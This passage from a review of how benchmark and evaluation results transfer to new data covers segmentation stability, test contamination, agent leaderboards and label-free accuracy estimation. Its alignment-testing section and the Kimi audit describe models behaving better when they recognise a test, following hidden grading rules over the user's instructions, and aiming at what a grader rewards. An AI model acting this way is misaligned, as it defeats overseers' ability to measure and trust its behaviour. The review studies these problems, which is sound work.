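2. Make a small change and run the model again. The change can be to the image, such as faint random noise, or inside the network, by switching off a few of its internal features at random.
3. Take all pixels that the model marked as part of an object in at least one run, and calculate the share that it marked in both.
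4. Take the median of this share over all images, and rank the models by it.

Suppose a model marks 1,000 pixels as mitochondria in the first run and 950 in the second, and 900 pixels are in both sets. It marked 1,050 different pixels across the two runs, so its score is 900/1,050, or 0.86, which is the IoU between the two predictions. The score excludes pixels that are background in both runs, because they make up most of an image and would make every model look stable. A "soft" version weights each unchanged pixel by the model's confidence in it.

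Separating individual cells needs a different comparison, because the numbers a model gives to cells are arbitrary and can change between runs. The method instead checks whether two pixels that share a cell in one run also share a cell in the other. The score falls if the second run splits a cell or merges two.

The method is based on the idea that a trained model separates pixels into classes along a boundary. A small amount of added noise will switch the class of many pixels from the new source if the boundary runs through a dense group of them, but it won't change the model's output if they are all far from the boundary. The noise therefore doesn't need to resemble the real difference between laboratories.

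Talks and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the true ones, which they calculated from labels. The table gives Kendall's tau averaged over the target datasets, using the soft version for the first two tasks.

| Task | Models | Target datasets | Noise added to the image | Features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking mitochondria | 15 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Marking nuclei | 7 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
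| Separating cells | 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Separating nuclei | 5 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A tau of 0.77 means the method put about 88% of pairs in the right order. On the mitochondria, the best of three earlier label-free methods had a tau of 0.25. LEEP did better, at 0.89, but it requires labels from the new source. Talks and colleagues also ranked five public cell models, including Cellpose-SAM, on images from a COVID-19 study, and got the order exactly right at three of four noise levels. One of the five had been trained on data from that study, so the study was not a new source for that model.

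Two features of the experiments probably make the method look somewhat better than it would be in a repository. First, in three of the four mitochondria comparisons, the candidates seem to have included models trained on the target dataset, which should be easy to rank near the top. Talks and colleagues left such models out only for the fruit-fly dataset, where the rank correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 on the others. That dataset is also by far the smallest, which could explain some of the difference. Second, for nuclei, the researchers deliberately chose target datasets on which the models' performance differed. Choosing among good models that perform similarly would be harder.

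The method can also fail completely. A model that marks every pixel as background gives the same output before and after the change, so it can look perfectly stable even though it has found nothing. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the score depends on how the software handles that case. A model that marks every pixel as part of an object gets a perfect score whatever the software. Talks and colleagues found that these collapsed models caused most of the serious errors, mainly among the worst performers. They suggest also checking how much each model's predictions differ from the other models' predictions. Looking at a few output images would also expose this failure.

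Mistakes are harder to notice when a model makes them consistently. Talks and colleagues adapted some models to the fruit-fly images by training them on their own predictions, and those that came from one rat dataset then consistently outlined structures that weren't mitochondria. Tau on that dataset was only 0.21, while it stayed between 0.64 and 0.78 on the other three. Cellpose-SAM and another generalist, µSAM, sometimes switched from outlining whole cells to outlining their nuclei, which lowers their accuracy on cells but not their stability. Because the scores measure only stability, a biologist also can't use them to determine whether even the top-ranked model is good enough to use.

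### A change of source that did little harm

Segmentation models sometimes perform almost as well on new data. In *Automated Segmentation of Coronal Brain Tissue Slabs for 3D Neuropathology*, Williams Ramirez, Zemlyanker and colleagues (2025) trained a network to separate slabs of human brain from the background in photographs taken during autopsies. They trained it on photographs of chemically fixed tissue from a centre in Massachusetts and fresh tissue from the University of Washington, and used 218 photographs of fixed tissue from Washington only for testing.

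| Measure | Familiar datasets | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Median Dice | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| Mean distance between outlines | 0.34 mm | 0.37 mm |
| Photographs with a mean distance above 2 mm | 2% | about 6% |

The median Dice score barely changed, but the share of photographs with serious errors roughly tripled, from about 3 of 159 familiar photographs to about 13 of 218 new ones. A median can't reveal such failures until they affect about half the images. With so few errors, some of the increase could be chance.

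This change of source was mild for several reasons. The network had already seen fixed tissue in the Massachusetts photographs and the Washington laboratory in the photographs of fresh tissue, and the new dataset combined the two. The Washington team had cut the tissue in both its sets into 4 mm slices with the same kind of modified meat slicer. Williams Ramirez and colleagues used rulers or markers in each photograph to bring all images to the same scale. The same small team also drew the reference outlines by a single rule, so the annotation convention did not change.

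The scoring was also lenient. The network wrongly marked extra slabs that appear in some photographs in the new dataset. Williams Ramirez and colleagues counted only errors within 10 mm of the correct slabs, since a user can easily mask the rest. Dice is also less sensitive to small errors on large objects. At the network's resolution of 0.5 mm per pixel, a round slab 8 cm across has a radius of 80 pixels, and an outline drawn one pixel too far out gives a Dice score of 0.99. The same error on a nucleus with a radius of 10 pixels gives 0.90.

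A laboratory can copy some of these conditions by calibrating its images to the scale of the training data and outlining a few of them by the same rule. But it can't assume the same result if its tissue, staining or camera is new to the model. Williams Ramirez and colleagues call the small number of sources a key limitation and want further tests at institutions that handle and photograph tissue differently.

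## Language models and agents

Large language models, like the vision-language models described earlier, have no clearly identifiable home source. They learn from text and code gathered across much of the web, which also contains many public benchmarks and their answers. A test can therefore stop being new in two ways, which *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls sample contamination and domain contamination. In sample contamination, the training data contain the test items or near-copies of them, so the test is no longer held out. In domain contamination, the training data contain other items of the same kind, so the model has already learned from data like that of the seemingly new source.

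### Drawings that were not new to the model

CLIP, the image model that did better than expected on some of the tests described earlier, shows how much domain contamination can matter. Many researchers took its accuracy on renditions (drawings, paintings and clip art) as evidence that it could transfer what it had learned from photographs. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or around 11 million, were other renditions.

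They then controlled the share of renditions directly. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They used the classifiers to assemble training sets of about 57 million images each, and trained CLIP from scratch on each set. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

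| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of the photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million of the photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data excluded them, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Some ability still transferred, since CLIP's 17.8% accuracy on renditions was far better than guessing among so many classes. Part of that accuracy may come from similar images left in the training data, because a filter with 98% precision would let through about a million images that aren't clearly photographs.

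This gives less reason to expect CLIP to do equally well on images that are rare on the web, which fits the earlier result that CLIP had no clear advantage on satellite images. CLIP is no less useful for sorting sketches, since that task benefits from a model trained on sketches.

### New questions in place of old ones

Researchers can check whether test questions leaked into a language model's training data by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of steps and answers of similar size. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem in a set of five succeeded 21.8%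 of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, so if a model scores lower on GSM1k, harder questions are unlikely to be the reason.

Among models available in 2024, the largest drop in accuracy was 8%. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the scores of the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, hardly changed. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But a model exposed to the test problems could still have learned to solve others. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, and it still solved over half of the new problems.

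Every model scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test by a similar amount, and their ranking stayed almost the same. When test questions leak into the training data, some models' scores rise more than others', which can distort the ranking as well as the scores themselves.

The strongest models' good results on GSM1k may not extend to harder material. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on competition problems that had new inputs but required the same computation as the originals. On AIME 2024, a set from an American school mathematics contest, average accuracy fell by 14.2 points (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 17.0), and every model did worse. Accuracy fell by only about one point on Beyond-AIME, a less widely circulated set altered in the same way. Familiarity with the published problems therefore explains the AIME drop better than awkward new numbers do. The effect of familiarity could be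 larger than the measured drop, because a model that has memorized how to solve the original problem can reuse the method on new inputs.

### Models that recite the test

A model can score well on a public test simply because it was trained on that test. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that were trained on nine public test scenarios and tested on a tenth. The models earned strong leaderboard scores but did not generalize meaningfully.

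*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports leaked test questions in released models. The researchers studied four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer matched. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions.

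| Model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8k leaked | Average score | Average without credit for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and five of the six pairs of models change order. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reproduced a typo from one of the originals.

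The adjusted scores are too low, though, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. ERNIE's GSM8k score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% because the adjustment counts only correct answers to the 19.9% of questions that it didn't reproduce. It therefore answered about 86% of those questions correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the figures are 97% and 99%. Some of the questions that ERNIE didn't reproduce may still have been in its training data, so this comparison may understate how much the leaks helped. Its score on unseen questions of the same kind probably lies somewhere between its adjusted and original scores, and finding out where would require a rebuilt test such as GSM1k.

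Contamination can also affect agents, which use a language model and tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Lo and Lo built the MaxxBench benchmark by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks and updating the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. The changed tasks may simply be harder, and the rerun had no control set like Beyond-AIME to rule this out.

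Kimi-K3.1-Pro's outputs also included grading rules that were not in its instructions. According to an automatic judge, this happened on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi-K3. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. The model might have guessed these, since choral ranges are fairly standard. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the result of an earlier audit of Kimi K3.1, in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model still followed the rule.

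### The same question in different forms

Even without any leak, a model that answers one version of a question correctly may get another version wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions, in families of four close variants, that people find easy. One example is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

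Much of this fall comes from requiring every answer in a set to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The lower score is more relevant to someone who wants to automate a job in which one wrong answer spoils the result, but it doesn't show that the variants were harder than the original questions.

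The stricter score also separates models that score nearly the same on a looser one. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success per family was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when every attempt had to succeed.

These figures don't estimate reliability in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed it in four tries, so the exam contains more pitfalls than a set of ordinary questions would. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter little to someone who only sends text. The scores also go out of date quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

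### Whether agent rankings carry over

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that a leaderboard should favour agents whose rank carries over to other data. They use "predictive validity" to mean the correlation between ranks on the benchmark and ranks outside it, which is narrower than the meaning introduced earlier. Their position paper reports no new controlled experiments. It cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues in which rankings on six agent benchmarks correlated with one another at between 0.32 and 0.85. It also relies on a 2025 competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment.

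*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes that competition. Teams developed their entries on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran the best entries on 11 hidden scenarios about types of equipment that the public ones didn't cover. Teams could change how the agent planned its work in one track and how it carried out a fixed plan in the other.

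| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average score on public scenarios | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average score on hidden scenarios | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Change in points | −11.30 | −1.40 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Scores in the planning track fell from the public to the hidden evaluation, but much of the ranking stayed the same. In the execution track, the public ranking did not predict the hidden one, even though the average score barely changed. A developer who checked only average scores would have wrongly concluded that the public execution results held up in the hidden evaluation.

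With only 11 scenarios, a score of 54% has a standard error of about 15 points. One team fell from 72.7% to 45.5% in the execution track, a difference of three scenarios. The 95% interval for the execution correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. The new equipment explains only part of the planning drop, because each team could submit up to 50 times and the organisers took its best public result, which will tend to be inflated by luck. Every entry ran on the same 2024 model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the competition compared prompts and workflows, not models.

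In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found much more stable rankings, but in an easier setting. Ndzomga tested whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks predict its result on all of them, using eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds (the programs that manage an agent's tools, memory and retries). The rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for newly submitted agents and unfamiliar scaffolds. Predictions of the scores themselves were less reliable, with R² falling from 0.90 to 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds.

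The agents' ranking was again more stable than their absolute scores. But the new agents were tested on tasks from the same benchmark. Ndzomga's recommended method keeps 30% to 56% of the tasks, which also count towards the full score, so some agreement between the subset and full results is guaranteed.

Rankings change more when the kind of task is new. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests how well models understand images when they have to act on them. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44 with rankings on three general benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On AgentVQA's spatial planning questions alone, the ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.895 with their ranking on an interactive benchmark of similar skills. A developer choosing a model for such work would learn more from a test that resembles the work than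 from a general one. The comparisons with general benchmarks used only 150 to 250 questions each, so noise accounts for some of the disagreement.

### From commonsense benchmarks to related tasks

A benchmark's name does not reliably indicate what its scores predict. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ranked 23 open-weight models on four commonsense benchmarks and on repaired versions of them. They compared these rankings with the models' rankings on eight tasks that should need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or a character's false belief. The models came from the Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, were released between 2022 and 2024, and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

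A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by an average of 5.7 to 7.3 places, depending on the benchmark and the scoring. Shuffling the 23 models at random would give an average difference of (23² − 1)/(3 × 23), or about 7.7 places, so on average these benchmarks predicted the task rankings only a little better than chance. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common.

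The average hides large differences between tasks. Model rankings on WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, correlated at 0.88 with rankings on false beliefs. Commonsense scores helped predict how model families left out of the analysis performed on false beliefs and on TRIP, a test of physical plausibility, but not on sarcasm or emotion in conversation. Repairing a benchmark's flawed questions did not reliably improve prediction.

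Small test sets explain some of the reshuffling. The smallest task has 31 examples, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. Gevers and Daelemans scored the probability that a model gave to each answer option, so the results may not extend to current models that reason at length before they answer. The eight tasks are also small tests, so they can at best approximate practical use.

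### The case for one general factor

A more optimistic view is that one general ability drives results on most benchmarks. If nothing else affected results, any sufficiently large test would rank models correctly for any task. In the simplest version of this view, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their correlations with the general ability. Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.9 with that ability would correlate at 0.81 with each other, and two at 0.7 would correlate at 0.49. The correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 among agent benchmarks are therefore compatible with a strong common factor, as long as most benchmarks also measure much that is specific to them.

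Several results support the general view. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compared how benchmarks in the same field rank models. In mathematics, Kendall's tau was 0.99 for one pair of benchmarks and 0.88 for another, meaning that they put 99% and 94% of model pairs in the same order. AIME 2024 agreed less with the others, with a tau of about 0.62 to 0.71. Gevers and Daelemans found that scores on general knowledge questions also predicted performance on false-belief tasks. After they controlled for model size, family and scores on such unrelated benchmarks, no correlation between commonsense benchmarks and tasks remained statistically significant. However, the analysis included only 23 models, so it could have missed real effects.

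*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 54 benchmarks across fields. The researchers started with the most independent benchmark and kept adding the one least correlated with those already chosen. After they had chosen 12, each of the other 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with one of the 12. Most of the collection is therefore partly redundant, but covering it still took 12 benchmarks rather than one, and two rankings with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance. The method may also overcount the independent benchmarks, because noise makes a benchmark look independent of the others.

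If general ability carries over to outside benchmarks, an estimate of it should predict results there better than a plain average score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested this for an agent leaderboard and found no conclusive advantage for the ability estimate on individual benchmarks, partly because few outside benchmarks covered the same models. On present evidence, a general factor can separate weak models from strong ones across many kinds of task, but it is too weak a basis for choosing between two strong models for a particular job.

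### From exams to paid work

A newly written exam avoids the problem of leaked questions. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes a reporter's test of several AI systems on the latest South Korean university entrance exam in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly, and the free version of ChatGPT got 60 right. The reporter didn't control settings or tool use, and a score of 74 out of 74 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 4%. But memorised answers are unlikely to explain a perfect score on a new paper, even if its format is familiar from earlier years.

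The same model does much worse on paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In Anthropic's results from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21%, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 41.3%.

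The level of performance clearly doesn't carry over from the exam to the projects. One likely reason is that an exam question is self-contained, while a project can fail at any of many steps. If a project has 20 steps and a single error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 92.5% of the time would finish about 21% of such projects, and one with a rate of 95.7% would finish about 41%. A gain of about three points on a test of single steps could then roughly double the amount of usable work. So a small lead on a benchmark near its ceiling may matter a great deal in practice, though we can't tell from the benchmark alone whether it will.

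### Tests of alignment

Developers also test alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They put the model in invented situations and count how often it deceives someone, exceeds its instructions or cheats. These situations are a different source from real use, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in the two.

When an agent behaves better in tests it recognises, test results can misstate both how often it exceeds its instructions and how much a new version improves. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The developer would report a large improvement, although the rate in ordinary tasks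 would still be 10%.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's system card also described more signs that the model could recognise an evaluation. However, the blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that, in use, the model often misjudges what users want, goes beyond the task and aims for what an AI grader would rate highly. Most of the feedback the post describes is negative.

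These complaints are weak evidence that the tests were wrong. Nobody counted how many tasks went well, dissatisfied users may be more likely to write about their experiences, and the complaints describe misjudged requests, whereas OpenAI measured improper actions. A sound comparison would score the same behaviour by the same rule in test situations and in a random sample of real tasks.

The edited task in the Kimi audit comes closer to such a comparison, because it differs from the original in only one instruction. Following the hidden rule earns a good score on the original task, but on the edited task it means ignoring what the user asked for.

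## Estimating performance on a new source without labels

A hospital considering buying a tumour detector usually has thousands of its own images but no labels for them. It can still run the detector on these images and record how confident the answers are and how often they differ from another model's. The held-out score is the same for every hospital, but a developer can use each hospital's unlabelled images to turn that score into an estimate for that hospital. Importance weighting, described earlier, does this by estimating how common each kind of input is at the new source. Other methods use the models' answers.

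### Counting confident answers

Most classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. Networks tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation data from the home source.
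2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of validation examples above it equals that accuracy.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled data. The share of examples above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images from its original hospital correctly, and exactly 900 of its answers have a confidence above 0.62. If 4,100 of its answers on 5,000 images from a new hospital are above 0.62, its estimated accuracy there is 82%.

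The 900 confident answers may not be the same as the 900 correct ones. For example, 40 of them could be wrong while 40 less confident answers are right. These errors cancel at the original hospital, and the method assumes they will also cancel at the new one. If 300 of the 4,100 confident answers at the new hospital are wrong and only 100 of the others are right, the true accuracy is 78%.

### Measuring how often models agree

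Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy on a new source using a group of models instead of one. Two models agree on an image if they give the same answer, so agreement can be measured without labels. They plotted many networks' accuracy on the new source against their accuracy on the original source, and found that when these points fall on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks fall on nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new source.

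An invented example needs only three models, with home accuracies of 95% (A), 92% (B) and 88% (C):

| Pair | Agreement at home | Agreement on the new source |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 93% | 84% |
| A and C | 90% | 80% |
| B and C | 87% | 76% |

After a probit transform of all six rates, the best-fitting line is

new = 0.823 × home − 0.218

Model A's home accuracy has a probit of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.136, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 87% on the new source. The estimates for B and C are 83% and 77%. Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair's agreement lies from the line, but it changes these estimates by less than 0.3 percentage points.

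The next table gives the fit of both lines and the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| New data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error, ALine-D | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
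| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Photographs from other camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Baek and colleagues report an error of 2% or less where the line holds. That is about right for seven of the eight such datasets they tested, but not for CIFAR-10.2. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Both lines fit almost perfectly, so a developer without labels would have no warning of the 4-point error.

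In the last two rows, the poor fit of the agreement line warns that the estimates may be wrong. ATC has no comparable check, and its errors in those rows are more than twice as large. The agreement method needs several models, but a developer can use copies of one network saved during training. With such copies, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

### When models share their mistakes

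Two models also agree when they make the same mistake. If they share too many mistakes on the new source, agreement stays high while accuracy falls, and the accuracy estimate is too high.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, analyse this problem in the Gaussian setting that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy. Even when accuracy falls exactly on a line in this setting, agreement may not, because it also depends on how similar the two classifiers are. They measure similarity by a cosine between the classifiers' weights, adjusted for the shape of the noise. For two classifiers with 84% accuracy on the original source, agreement stays close to the line for any similarity between roughly −0.2 and 0.8 when the line's slope is 0.9, but only between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 when the slope is 0.4. The method therefore tolerates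 the least variation in similarity when the new source reduces accuracy most.

Agreement can also fit a line poorly when accuracy fits one well, which wrongly suggests that accuracy can't be predicted. In an experiment with classifiers built on CLIP's features, agreement had a noticeably worse linear fit than accuracy on 6 of 19 kinds of image damage. For one type of random noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement.

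Shared mistakes are a particular risk with large pretrained models, because developers often change them only slightly to fit a new task. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned many copies of the same pretrained model, varying one source of randomness at a time. The table gives ALine-D's error as a percentage of the true score.

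| What differed between copies | Damaged CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Order of the training examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Choice of training examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% |

The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the copies differed in their random starting values. When they differed in other ways, their agreement fell too little on new data. Even the best result on damaged images is imprecise, since an error of 14.6% is almost 9 percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 60%.

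Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so agreement between models could become less useful for estimating accuracy as models improve.

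### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Papers that introduce an estimation method often test it on artificially damaged images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models, measuring the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracy. One method in the table below, neighbourhood invariance, checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the image is altered, much like the stability ranking of segmentation models described earlier.

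| New data | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 5 of 10 |
| Other camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 of 10 |
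| CheXpert, women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 of 10 |

Held-out accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, so the near-perfect results there are less impressive than they look. Yu and colleagues did not include held-out accuracy as a baseline, so their results don't show how much unlabelled images improve on it. On Camelyon17, where held-out accuracy is a poor guide and a better one would be most useful, choosing models by agreement would favour the worse ones. Yet when Baek and colleagues tested other models on Camelyon17, agreement had the smallest average error of the six methods compared, so a method can give the closest estimates of accuracy and still be unsafe for ranking models.

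The last three rows contain groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Most of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs of faces are women, so models learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour and label blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. A model that depends more on the shortcut can be more confident and less accurate, which would explain why some correlations are negative.

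Each of these groups also has only one correct label, which could itself be a problem. Yu and colleagues checked this with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They tested five methods on one category of object at a time, with no strong shortcut present, and the average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. This suggests that the shortcuts are the main cause.

A developer can't avoid the failures by always using the method that did best on one of these groups. The method that compares a model's average confidence on the original source and on the new data had a correlation of 0.83 on Waterbirds but −0.75 on CheXpert, and a developer would have needed labels to tell which case applied.

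### Ranking sources instead of models

A company with one model may want to know which sources it will do worst on, for example to decide where to collect labels first. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, studied this for classifiers that detect offensive tweets from 15 American cities or judge the sentiment of reviews in 15 Amazon product categories. They gave a second model examples of the classifier's correct and incorrect answers from one city or category. The second model then predicted which texts from the other cities or categories the classifier would get wrong. They ranked those cities or categories by the predicted number of errors.

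| Model that predicts errors | Rank correlation, cities | Rank correlation, product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The best error predictor for the cities did not work for the product categories, partly because the classifiers' true accuracy varied less between categories. The standard deviation was 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 between cities, so smaller errors could change the ranking. When Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the differences in accuracy, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the ranking is most reliable when some sources are much worse than others, which is also when a company most needs it. But the smaller differences can't be the whole explanation, since Llama and Gemma did equally well on the cities and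 very differently on the categories.

### A foundation model as reference

A model's own confidence can't reveal when it is confidently wrong, but a second model with different training might. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP as the second model. Its method, FRAP, first adjusts CLIP's confidence to a scale similar to the tested model's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and scores how well the tested model matches this average. A threshold chosen on data from the original source, as in ATC, turns the scores into an estimated error rate.

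Across 18 shifted datasets, FRAP's estimates were wrong by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and 8.5 for ATC. The errors varied widely between datasets. On naturally different versions of CIFAR-10, FRAP was wrong by 2.1 points and ATC by 12.0. On handwritten digits, FRAP was wrong by 12.4 points, while a simple comparison of average confidence was wrong by only 2.0.

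When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Much of FRAP's performance therefore doesn't depend on the information in CLIP's predictions. With SigLIP, a similar foundation model, the error was 7.3 points, or 5.7 with SigLIP's original confidence scale. These choices change the error by more than FRAP's 0.2-point lead over the best earlier method, and Li, Zhao and colleagues don't settle how to choose a reference.

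### What unlabelled data cannot show

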